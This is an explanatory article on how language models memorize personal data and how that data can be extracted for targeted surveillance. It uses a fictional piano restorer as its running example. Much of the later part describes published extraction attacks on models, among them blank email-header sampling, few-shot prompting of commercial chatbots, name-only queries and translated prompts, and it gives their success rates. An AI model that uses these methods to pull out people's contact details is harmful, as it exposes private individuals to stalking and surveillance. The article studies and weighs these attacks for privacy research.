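# Personal data memorized in AI models and its use in targeted surveillance

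## How personal data enters a model, and why surveillance is a concern

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text, and it is the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public web. A good deal of that text, such as staff directories, obituaries, court reports and old forum arguments, is about real people. It therefore contains personal data, which European law defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The model memorizes some of these details, and a user can get it to reproduce them. Many chatbots can also search the web while they answer, so they can assemble details about a person that were never in their training text.

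Both abilities are useful to someone who wants to watch a particular person. How much each one helps depends on how facts about people get into a model.

### From web page to weights

Language models are trained to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. The completions are close to random at first and improve as developers repeat this adjustment on a vast scale. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the text portion of Claude Opus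 5's training data at more than ten trillion tokens.

Suppose several trade directories invite customers to call Odile Brannock, a fictional piano restorer, and print her phone number right after her name. The basic training procedure treats that line like any other text. If the line appears often enough, the digits of her number become the most likely continuation of her name, and in that sense the model's weights store the number. Researchers call this memorization and measure it by testing whether a model can complete passages from its training text.

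OpenAI states on its page that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on". This is right in the sense that the models contain no saved web pages, but their weights could still reproduce a particular line. On the same page, OpenAI describes removing duplicate content "to reduce the risk of repeating training data" and acknowledges that answers may sometimes include personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet.

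*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces how personal information, like Odile's number in a directory, can end up in a training set. It examines CommonPool, a widely used dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. First, someone, not necessarily the person described, uploads the information to a website. An archive then copies the site, in this case Common Crawl, a nonprofit that takes snapshots of the web. Curators filter the archive into a dataset, which developers download and use to train a model. CommonPool's curators tried to protect people, for instance by running software that blurs faces. Hong and colleagues still found credit card and passport numbers in the dataset. They estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show individuals' résumés and that the blurring software missed at least 100 million real faces.

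CommonPool is used to train image models, so those counts do not apply to the text used to train chatbots. But the two share a source, Common Crawl, which Anthropic's summary lists alongside the company's own crawler, ClaudeBot. CommonPool draws on snapshots from 2014 to 2022, and many site owners began telling AI crawlers to stay away only from 2023.

Odile could not easily find out whether her directory entry was in a model's training data. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Irish research group AI Accountability Lab, reports that none of the summaries the group found names the specific websites a developer crawled. Most mention Common Crawl without giving the version, so an outsider cannot tell which snapshot to check.

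Developers filter some personal data out of training text. OpenAI, for example, says it excludes sites known to aggregate personal information and tries to reduce what remains. But a filter that removed every name and address would also remove biographies, news and much of history. Both OpenAI and Anthropic describe the personal data in their training text as "incidental".

### User conversations and the second stage of training

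Predicting bulk text is only the first stage of training, called pre-training. In the second stage, post-training, people and software grade the model's answers, and further training on smaller, chosen sets of examples (fine-tuning) pushes the model towards the answers that graders prefer. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024), since replaced by a newer version, described the two stages in these terms and added that the company trains its models not to disclose personal data learned in training, even when a user asks for it. Post-training of this kind changes how the model responds to requests but does not necessarily remove what pre-training put into the weights.

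Post-training can also add personal data to a model, because developers may train on chats in which people reveal a great deal about themselves. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Four of the six appear to include children's chats. Anthropic adopted this default only in September 2025, having previously trained on chats only if users opted in, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Business customers usually get more protective terms. OpenAI, for example, does not train on their data unless they opt in.

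A training opt-out applies only to the chats of the person who set it. If one of Odile's customers pastes an email from her into a chatbot to get help with a reply, the customer's settings determine whether Odile's address and her remarks about her bad back can be used for training.

Chats may matter more than their volume suggests. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) argues that privacy research has focused on the wrong problem. Mireshghallah and Li consider word-for-word leakage of pre-training text "overrated" as a threat, especially for items that occur fewer than four times. They take fine-tuning more seriously because it repeats a smaller set of text more often, which favors memorization.

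### Who holds the weights

Once training ends, a model's weights are a file, and much depends on who has it. Most people reach a model through a company's service. The company keeps the file on its own servers and can screen requests, block answers, close accounts and replace the model. Much of the protection can therefore sit outside the file. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report published in September, describes two products with identical weights, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1, for the general public, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and the company relaxes some of them in Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers.

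Other developers publish the file, so anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware without the developer's supervision. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report from the Centre for Future Generations, notes that nobody can recall these models after release and that users can get round the built-in safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning the model again. A company that keeps the file to itself might still suppress Odile's number, but it can't do so once copies are on thousands of private disks.

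### Four sources of a statement about a person

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Odile and gets a paragraph back. Each statement in it came from one of four sources, and the wording usually doesn't show which.

A model that gives out a person's phone number could be recalling it from directories that repeated it in the training data, which requires no internet connection. This happens to obscure people as well as famous ones. In *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with a snippet of web text and got back one man's work address, email, phone and fax numbers. A web search found those details on only six pages. The researchers noted that search engines draw on the same public pages but show personal data in a setting that everyone understands, while a model might produce it in the middle of a customer-service chat.

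The model could have produced Odile's age by attribute inference, which means guessing a fact from clues without having stored it. Suppose the user pastes in posts she wrote under a nickname, in which she complains about cancelled ferries and mentions finishing school the year euro notes arrived. The model guesses that she is in her early forties and lives near Saltmere. Neither fact is written on any page, and deleting her from the training data wouldn't prevent the guess, because the user supplied the clues and the model learned the general knowledge from many other sources.

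If a chatbot reports where a woman named Odile will be next Thursday, it could have retrieved that information from the web. For example, it might search while answering, find a concert programme that a choir posted last week, and report that she is singing in the concert. The model's weights may contain nothing about her. If the choir takes the page down, the chatbot should eventually stop giving this answer, whereas a memorized phone number remains in the weights even after every directory has deleted it.

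The birthday a model gives for her could also be made up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues give a statistical explanation. They prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify sentences if used to sort valid ones from plausible errors. Birthdays follow no pattern that would help with this sorting, and each person has 364 wrong dates to one right one. After pre-training, a model should therefore get such facts wrong at a rate no lower than the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Post-training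 could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for that one, so guessing always scores at least as well.

Almost by definition, facts about private people appear in the training data once or not at all. This makes fabrication a particular risk for someone like Odile, and a model can mix invented details with true ones. Wallace and colleagues describe a generated news story about a real murder that named the victim of an unrelated killing as the culprit.

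Mireshghallah and Li similarly classify privacy incidents by whether the model acts as a data store, an inference engine or a search engine. They leave out fabrication, presumably because an invented birthday doesn't leak anyone's data. But fabrication belongs in any account of surveillance, since someone acting on a false address can still go to a real person's home.

### Surveillance as a chain of steps

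Targeted surveillance means gathering information about a chosen individual in order to watch, find or influence them. The watcher may be a police force or an intelligence service, and may equally be an employer or a former partner. The work breaks down into steps, and all of them are older than AI:

1. Find the person. The watcher settles who the target is, starting from a name, a photograph or an anonymous account.
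2. Collect. The watcher gathers whatever exists: Odile's directory entries, the choir's programme, her posts, a property record.
3. Link the records. The watcher decides which items belong to the same human being, for example that the ferry-hating nickname is Odile.
4. Infer. The watcher works out what no single record states, such as when her workshop stands empty.
5. Locate or act. The watcher waits outside the concert, calls her employer, makes an arrest, or breaks into an account.

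Linking small facts together can identify a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's classic result that postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87% of the US population. Mistakes in linking do the most damage, because everything inferred after a wrong link describes somebody else. When someone acts on the data, the useful fact is often trivial. Mireshghallah and Li show a chatbot's research mode finding the name of a person's cat in a comment buried in a web page's code, and pet names are a common answer to password-recovery questions.

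The four sources of a statement play a role at different steps in the chain. Retrieval helps with finding and collecting. Attribute inference helps with the fourth step and much of the third. Recall could supply an item for the collection, or a starting clue when the watcher has little else. Fabrication introduces false information into any step where it occurs.

### Practical obscurity

For most people, the effort required has blocked this chain. The facts were public, but they were in different places and nobody had a good enough reason to gather them. American law calls this condition practical obscurity, a term from a 1989 Supreme Court case. Journalists had asked the FBI for a man's rap sheet, the compiled record of his arrests and convictions, arguing that each entry had already been public in some court record. According to Salem Press, a reference publisher, the entries spanned decades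 and were scattered across different courthouses, which made them hard to find and combine. The Court let the FBI withhold the file, reasoning that "a strong privacy interest inheres in the nondisclosure of compiled computerized information", as quoted in guidance from the US Department of Justice.

A compilation can therefore be sensitive even when each piece is not. But the ruling only governed what a government agency had to hand over. Private citizens could still collect the records themselves from each courthouse, though the expense deterred them.

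Lermen and colleagues argue that the cost of identifying the people behind anonymous accounts has collapsed. In their experiments, an AI agent with web search, working from a summary of someone's posts, often named the person who wrote them, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. They note that a skilled investigator would spot the same clues, but at a higher cost. Their conclusion that practical obscurity "no longer holds" is probably a little strong for careful people, because most of the accounts they tested belonged to users who had openly linked their real identity, and the researchers removed the link before the test. Still, at a few dollars per attempt, someone conducting surveillance can afford many failures.

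That result concerns agents that search the web, so it doesn't show what the weights themselves add. Mireshghallah and Li would say they add little. They found that nearly half of the 1,322 privacy papers they reviewed from leading AI and security conferences deal with the leakage of training data, while inference and the gathering of scattered public facts, which they think more dangerous, get very little attention. The man on six web pages, the chats that now flow into training, and open-weight files that no one can recall all count against their view. The first question is therefore how much memorized data adds to what a search engine or a commercial database already offers a watcher. The second is what can limit the harm, whether law, changes to training or controls on finished models. The answer to the second depends heavily on the first, because removing Odile's number from the weights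 does not remove it from the choir's web page.

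## How a model memorizes a personal detail and how this is measured

A model learns Odile Brannock's phone number during training without being told to, because it can predict her line of the directory well only by storing the number in its weights.

### Why better prediction means storing rare strings

Training lowers the loss, which for each token is −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is zero for a token given a probability of 1 and 3.3 bits for one given a probability of 0.1.

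A model lowers its loss on most text by learning general rules. A model that has learned some English will expect "right" after "Instead of turning left, she turned", and the same knowledge helps it predict millions of other sentences. No general rule predicts Odile's phone number. A model that knows only what phone numbers look like can give each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1, so its loss on the whole number is about 33 bits. If training adjusts the weights until each correct digit gets a probability of 0.9 after her name and the earlier digits, the loss drops to 1.5 bits. The weights must then hold the other 32 bits or so, because the prompt doesn't supply them.

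*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines memorization by comparing the trained model with a reference model that has learned the general patterns of the text but not the particular item. The amount memorized is log₂(p_model / p_ref), where p_model and p_ref are the probabilities the two models assign to the whole string, or zero if the trained model's probability is no higher than the reference's. Under this definition, a model that completes a simple sum has memorized nothing, because the reference model can do the sum too.

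A single exposure usually isn't enough, because each training step changes the weights only slightly and later text changes the same weights again. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) traced this process in Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. Passages that Pythia memorized after more than five copies responded strongly to their own appearances in training, but the rest of the data kept pushing the weights the other way, so these passages needed repetition to stay memorized. Passages memorized from five copies or fewer responded less to their own appearances, but other text hardly disturbed them. That fits the report by Wallace and colleagues that GPT-2 reproduced usernames that occur only twice on the web. The explanation still rests on only 128 passages and on training steps that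 had to be simulated because Pythia's published files lack some of the data needed to replay the original steps.

### Two tests for a stored item

GPT-2's average loss was nearly identical on its training text and on new text, so an average can't show what a model has stored. Researchers test individual passages instead. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if two things hold:

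1. The training data contains some k-token passage c directly followed by s.
2. Given c, the model outputs exactly s under greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token.

In symbols, every token of s must satisfy s_t = argmax_v Pr(v | c, s₁ … s_{t−1}).

Chatbots usually don't decode greedily. They draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculate how likely the string is to turn up at all. The probability of producing it in one attempt is the product over its tokens:

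p = Pr(s₁ | c) × Pr(s₂ | c, s₁) × Pr(s₃ | c, s₁, s₂) × …

The probability of producing it at least once in n independent attempts is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of producing the string, the chance that all n = 1,000 attempts fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the string appears at least once with a probability of about 63%. Raising that to 90% takes about 2,300 attempts. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can calculate p from one pass over the passage, without making any of these attempts. Someone without that access would get one right number among many wrong ones, but can often find out which is right, for example by calling if it is a phone number.

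Greedy decoding misses much of the text a model has memorized. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the model produced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token passage correctly. The true next token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and did not return to the passage. Random sampling produced the entire passage in 16.2% of attempts. Across 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was part of the training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters (weights), while random sampling extracted 9.04% with enough attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%.

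The greedy rate can also overstate what an ordinary user will see. The smaller of those two models needed more than 17 attempts per passage before the share of passages it had an even chance of producing reached the greedy rate.

### Copies, model size, context and training time

In early work on what drives memorization, Carlini and colleagues tested open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on passages from the models' training data. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages that could be extracted by 19 percentage points. Passages with more copies in the data were easier to extract. Longer prompts also increased extraction, with the largest model completing 33% of the test passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

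Those percentages come from a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text. The estimate for the training data as a whole was at least 1%. Carlini and colleagues expected memorization to get worse as models grew, unless developers took steps against it.

Text that appears often on the web also differs from rare text in other ways, so these trends couldn't show the effect of repetition alone. To measure that effect, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, generated biographies of invented people, including birthdays, email addresses and random ID strings. They inserted each biography into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. A model's performance on the biographies with zero copies shows how well it can guess, and any performance above that level comes from memorization.

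The experiment confirmed that larger models memorize from fewer copies, but it changed the picture in other respects:

- **The size of the training set counts as well as the number of copies.** A model trained on 100 billion tokens memorized the same inserted text better than one trained on 500 billion.
- **Models forget.** When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When they came only in the last quarter, it memorized more than if they had been spread throughout.
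- **Different wordings can help recall.** At high repetition, a model trained on paraphrased biographies answered better from the name alone than one trained on exact copies.

With 16 copies in 100 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced or picked out missing details with almost 100% accuracy when the prompt supplied the other facts in the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name. Wei and colleagues put the training set for Meta's Llama 3 models at 15 trillion tokens. If only relative frequency mattered, the same effect would take about 2,400 copies in a set that size. Few private people's details appear that often. But some models trained on that much data have far more than 8 billion parameters, which tends to reduce the number of copies needed, so 2,400 is not a reliable safety threshold.

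Training longer on the same data works much like adding copies of it, while continuing with fresh text adds new items to memorize and overwrites old ones. Much of the memorization happens early. Eichin and colleagues found that after 10,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the passages it eventually memorized. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports that larger Pythia models memorize faster, but Eichin and colleagues say their results on the same model family contradict this.

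### Real contact details in Pythia

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measure the memorization of personal data most directly. They ran software over the Pile, Pythia's public training set, to flag email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) and North American phone numbers. They then checked samples by hand and kept 483 genuine items. For each item, they gave the model up to 80 tokens of the text immediately before it in the original document and had the model continue by greedy decoding.

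The model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly. The one with 160 million reproduced 2.7%. The type of data mattered a great deal:

| Parameters | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers | Phone numbers written with +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
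| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

The percentages in the phone columns are based on few cases. They imply that the largest model got 2 of 61 ordinary numbers right and 4 of 81 numbers written with the country code. Email and IP addresses account for nearly all of the 13.6%, and results for these stopped improving with model size at 2.8 billion parameters.

In the paper's curve, the average similarity between the model's output and the true item stayed flat between 70,000 and 143,000 training steps, although the abstract also lists more training among the things that increase memorization. The flat curve fits the finding that much of the memorization happens early.

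The test gave the model the exact preceding text, which limits what the 13.6% means for surveillance. Someone who has the 80 tokens before Odile's number usually has the page with the number on it. Subramani and colleagues also tried shorter prompts, and with ten tokens the largest model still scored 0.34 on average, on a scale where 1 is an exact match. But partial matches raise that score, so a wrong address at a common email provider can score fairly well.

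### Memory or a good guess

An exact match can also come from clues in the prompt. If a page lists a fax number just before a phone number that differs by one digit, a model can get the phone number nearly right without having stored it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked how often this happens by testing multilingual models on personal data from the models' training text in 32languages, using the 100 preceding tokens as the prompt. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

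They then measured how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt. This overlap averaged 85% for the phone numbers the largest model got right and 18% for those it got wrong. When they kept only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language. They concluded that earlier studies had mistaken pattern completion for memorization.

Some of Subramani's 13.6% is probably this kind of guesswork, because the study did not screen out such clues. But guesswork can't explain the results for all models. The invented biographies in *Hubble* included random ID strings that no pattern predicts, and the zero-copy comparison rules out guessing. It seems more likely that models do memorize personal details that recur often enough, and that tests on ordinary web pages exaggerate how often this happens.

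A correct guess at Odile's email address is as useful to someone trying to reach her as a memorized one. Deleting her from the training data prevents only memorization, so the model could still guess the address.

### Membership inference

Extraction gets an item of training data out of a model. Membership inference tests only whether an item the tester already has was in the training data. The simplest method computes the model's loss on the item and classifies it as training data if the loss is unusually low. A stronger method trains many similar models, some with the item and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

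In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to 1 billion parameters to run the strong version of the attack. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Under typical training conditions the attack stayed below 0.7, and it did not get steadily better as models grew. Ten passes over the same data raised the attack's AUC on one model from 0.573 to 0.797.

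They also checked whether passages identified as training data could be extracted. Of the 1,000 passages that the test marked most confidently as training data, 713 really were, but none of these was practical to extract. The easiest had a probability of about 0.00001 per attempt, so by the formula above an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it. It can therefore be possible to detect that a model was trained on a passage even when extracting the passage is impractical. A real extraction, however, does show that the text was in the training data.

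Membership inference is of little use to a watcher because it starts from a record the watcher already holds. It could confirm something only where being in a particular collection, such as a set of messages from a patients' forum, is itself revealing. It is also a weak aid to extraction. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports that elaborate versions rank candidate answers only marginally better than the model's own probabilities do, though some help to remove false positives afterwards. Membership inference is more useful to Odile, who could use it to check whether a developer trained on her posts, but a test with an AUC below 0.7 gives only weak evidence about any single post.

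### How much a whole model can hold

To measure how much a model can memorize in total, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so any reduction in loss must come from memorization. The amount memorized grew with the size of the dataset until it leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other estimates differ by setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own small models, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

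At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention one such model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of storage per token, so the model cannot have stored most of the text word for word. Yet it could hold some 870 million phone numbers at 33 bits each, if it stored nothing else. Capacity is therefore very little help in determining whether a model has stored a particular number.

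On real text, the small models memorized until they were full and then began to rely on general patterns. After Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from a large training set, greedy decoding completed passages from it no more often than unseen ones, and the passages it did complete were predictable text. This supports the view that repetition causes most memorization, although an average over ordinary passages could easily miss a few rare items that were memorized.

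### Models that don't write from left to right

All of these results concern models that generate text from left to right, one token at a time. Diffusion language models instead start with blanks and fill in several positions at a time, over a number of steps. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model of each kind on the same data, then fine-tuned both on the Enron emails. They gave each model 3,000 prompts that led up to an email address and counted the addresses it had at least a 50% chance of producing within 10,000 attempts. The count was 213 for the left-to-right model and 16 for the diffusion model.

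The diffusion model reproduced 16 addresses when it filled in one token at a time and none when it filled in the whole address at once. Luo and colleagues prove that filling in fewer tokens at each step raises the chance of exact recall, assuming that more correct context never makes the next token harder to predict. With the same change, a much larger diffusion model, with 8 billion parameters, went from 9 addresses to 179. That is still fewer than the left-to-right model with 1.1 billion parameters reproduced, even though the larger model had seen about 150 times as much training text. Part of the gap may come from the test, which asks models to continue preceding text, the task on which left-to-right models train.

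## Extracting personal data from trained models

Unlike most researchers who measure memorization, someone trying to extract personal data from a model usually doesn't have its training text, but can send prompts, read the answers and sometimes see the probabilities the model assigns to tokens.

Extraction attacks differ most in whose data they recover. Some recover details about whichever people appear in the model's output, which would suit a spammer. Targeted surveillance requires details about a particular person, and attacks on a chosen person rarely succeed unless the attacker already has a good deal of information.

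### Attacks that yield anyone's data

The simplest attack is untargeted sampling. The attacker sends prompts that contain no personal details, collects many outputs, and searches them for strings that look like email addresses or phone numbers. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tried this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its training data includes the Enron emails, about half a million messages that became public during the investigation of the energy company. They gave GPT-J 5,000 prompts, each containing only an email header with empty sender, recipient and subject lines. On average over three runs, the outputs contained 374 distinct addresses from the Enron emails.

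A blank header probably works because it looks like the start of a training email. Prompts made from the first twelve words of real training emails produced 413 addresses, only slightly more, but they raised the number of real phone numbers from 76 to 180.

Most of the email addresses these models produce are invented. In the blank-header runs, GPT-J produced 4,963 distinct addresses, and about one in 13 was real. A smaller model, GPT-Neo, produced 1,632 when prompted with sentences that lead up to an address, and 27 were real. Earlier researchers had run the same prompts on the same model and reported 245 addresses without separating the real ones from the invented ones. Makhlouf and colleagues could separate them because they had a list of the addresses in the training data, but an attacker would have to test each one.

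How often an item appears in the training data largely determines whether it can be extracted. Across all seven models and 315,000 outputs, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occur once in the training data and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occur at least 50 times. The rate for phone numbers likewise rose from 1.4% to 26.3%. The rate stays low up to about 13 copies and then climbs steeply. Odile Brannock's phone number, printed in a few trade directories, would be in the low range. The researchers recovered 64 (1.5%) of the 4,323 phone numbers with four or five copies.

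The list has 86,689 people or mailboxes, and a single blank-header run on GPT-J recovers about 0.4% of them. A watcher would therefore have poor odds of recovering a particular target's entry, even if they knew the target was on the list.

#### Optimized prompts against fine-tuned models

A company might fine-tune an open model on its customers' emails and then offer it as a service. *Private Investigator* (Keum, Shin and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on such a model by someone who doesn't have the fine-tuning data but can query the model and see its token probabilities. The attacker first tests prompts on a substitute model whose training data they do have, and keeps the ones that extract the largest amount of real personal data in the most varied contexts. They then use these prompts on the company's model, favoring the ones whose outputs have a high probability under that model.

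The largest amount of personal data came from Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters that Keum and colleagues had fine-tuned on Enron emails. From 200,000 generated texts, they extracted 6,079 email addresses, about 8% of the distinct addresses in the fine-tuning data, and 2,954 phone numbers, about 15%.

The optimized prompts account for only part of Private Investigator's results. The paper's headline gain of 1,254 addresses is over the weakest of four earlier attacks. The strongest, which simply starts from snippets of web text, found 5,732 addresses, 347 fewer than Private Investigator. Private Investigator beat all four in 17 of 24 comparisons, but most of the exposure seems to come from the fine-tuning itself. This supports Mireshghallah and Li's view that fine-tuning is a bigger worry than pre-training.

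#### Few-shot prompting

Few-shot prompting means putting worked examples in the prompt so that the model continues the pattern. Cheng, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Effective PII Extraction from LLMs through Augmented Few-Shot Learning*, used it on four commercial models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They collected the contact details of 50 people in a chosen occupation from the web, and used some of these as examples when asking for the details of someone else in that occupation. Whenever a web search confirmed an answer, they added that person to the pool of examples. For accountants, GPT-4o's success rate was 65.0% with these additions and 24.2% when the examples stayed the same.

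In 8,000 queries about lawyers, accountants, doctors and journalists, the models gave real details for 3,912 people, a success rate of 48.9%. The model queries cost $0.012 per person, not counting the web searches that checked the answers.

The 48.9% success rate uses a lenient standard. Only 1,187 of the answers counted as successes had the name, email address and phone number all correct, and the others matched on the name and one contact detail. A model can often guess a work email address from a name and an occupation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and when choosing examples they scored a match on name and email alone as a failure, but they included such matches in the 48.9%.

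For surveillance, how the answers were checked is a bigger limitation. An answer counted as real only if a web search found the details on a public page, so a search engine could already find the details of all 3,912 people. Cheng and colleagues also searched web archives for the details in the 4,088 failed answers, and found 37 email addresses and 90 phone numbers whose pages had since gone offline. In those 127 cases, a model gave out details that a live search would no longer find, although the archives still held them.

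### Attacks on a chosen person

To extract a particular person's data, the attacker needs a starting point. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2025) compared several starting points, again using GPT-J and the Enron emails. They tried to extract the email addresses of 308 people and the phone numbers of 436, all of whom appear in the training data. For some attacks, they also assumed the attacker had data about up to 64 other people in the same collection.

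The table shows the share of people whose details were extracted, first with the best single query and then with 164 to 768 queries per person. With multiple queries, one correct answer counts as a success.

| What the attacker has | Email, one query | Email, many queries | Phone, one query | Phone, many queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's name | 2.6% | 14.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| The name, and other people's names and details as examples | 8.1% | 23.4% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
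| The same, plus the model's weights, to tune the prompt | 8.1% | 21.7% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| The name, and passages from other people's training documents | 8.8% | 28.9% | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| The text that comes just before the target's details | 15.6% | 39.0% | 4.1% | 11.7% |

Asking a model for the personal data associated with a name is the extraction method closest to ordinary surveillance, since a watcher often has only a name. Repeated queries raised the success rate for email addresses more than fivefold. The success rate for phone numbers was 0.5%, or two people out of 436.

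The attacker must then find the right answer among as many as 256. Nakka and colleagues suggest checking by sending an email or calling the number, but this could alert the target.

Prompting the model to continue a known document worked best, with a success rate for email addresses of 39.0% in one of the paper's tables and 33.6% in another. The same method produced the 13.6% result in Pythia. It is mainly useful to someone conducting surveillance who has only part of a document, such as a cropped screenshot.

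Fine-tuning made name-only attacks more successful. With 256 queries per person, an attacker who had only the name could extract 58.1% of the email addresses from a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, compared with 14.0% from the original. Someone who wanted Odile's address would therefore do better with a model her insurer had fine-tuned on customer emails, if they could get access to it, than with a general one.

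Cheng and colleagues report much higher rates for people the attacker has singled out. The attacker starts with a name and an occupation, has a model write a short description of the person and guess their email domain and telephone area code, then puts this material into a few-shot prompt. For people whose details appear in the Pile, the public dataset used to train GPT-J, GPT-4's success rate for email addresses was 36.6% with the name alone and 80.1% with the added material. For phone numbers, it rose from 26.9% to 70.9%. On a collection of news articles, the rate for phone numbers rose from 3.6% to 25.6%.

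These rates probably overstate what a real attacker could do. Cheng and colleagues chose prompt examples that shared the target's email domain or area code, so the prompt already contained part of the answer. The model still had to produce the other seven digits of a North American phone number, so the 70.9% is hard to explain by guessing. But the researchers collected the numbers by automatic pattern matching, and some may belong to press offices or switchboards that appear on many pages. The same method never got above 2.5% on the phone numbers used in earlier studies, most of them from the Enron emails.

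#### Translated documents

The known document doesn't have to be in the original language. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, using English web pages from the Pile that contain 4,695 email addresses, 3,000 phone numbers and 9,005 Twitter handles. They prompted seven open models with the 200 tokens before each item, first in English and then machine-translated into French, Italian, Spanish and German. A web search for a sample of 600 translated passages found no copies, so the translations were almost certainly not in the models' training data.

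The counts for three of the models show how many items each one reproduced exactly:

| Model | Emails, English prompt | Emails, French prompt | Phones, English prompt | Phones, French prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 726 | 121 | 495 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 329 | 195 | 388 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 328 | 210 | 285 | 54 |

Most of the results for GPT-J, which was trained mostly on English, did not hold after translation. Far more held for Llama and Qwen, which were trained on many languages. Nazare and colleagues conclude that multilingual models store a memorized item in a form shared by several languages, so a privacy test in English alone would understate the risk.

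Rewording the passage reduced how much personal data the models reproduced more than translating it did. Given English paraphrases, they produced only a quarter to a third as many email addresses and Twitter handles as with the original text, and given paraphrases in another language, about a tenth as many. Someone conducting surveillance who remembers roughly what a deleted page was about would therefore get little from this method, but someone with a faithful translation might succeed.

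### The case that most leakage is a good guess

All of these success rates share the possible flaw that Luo and colleagues pointed out in their multilingual test: the prompt may give the answer away. They measure how much of the answer the prompt already contains with a simple formula:

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

Here s is the item to extract, p is the prompt, LCS(s, p) is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters they share, and |s| is the length of the item. The calculation ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation. A value of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means the whole item is already in the prompt.

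For an email address, they calculate the overlap separately for the part before the @ sign (ℓ) and the domain without its ending (d), and average the two by length:

c = (|ℓ| × c(ℓ, p) + |d| × c(d, p)) / (|ℓ| + |d|)

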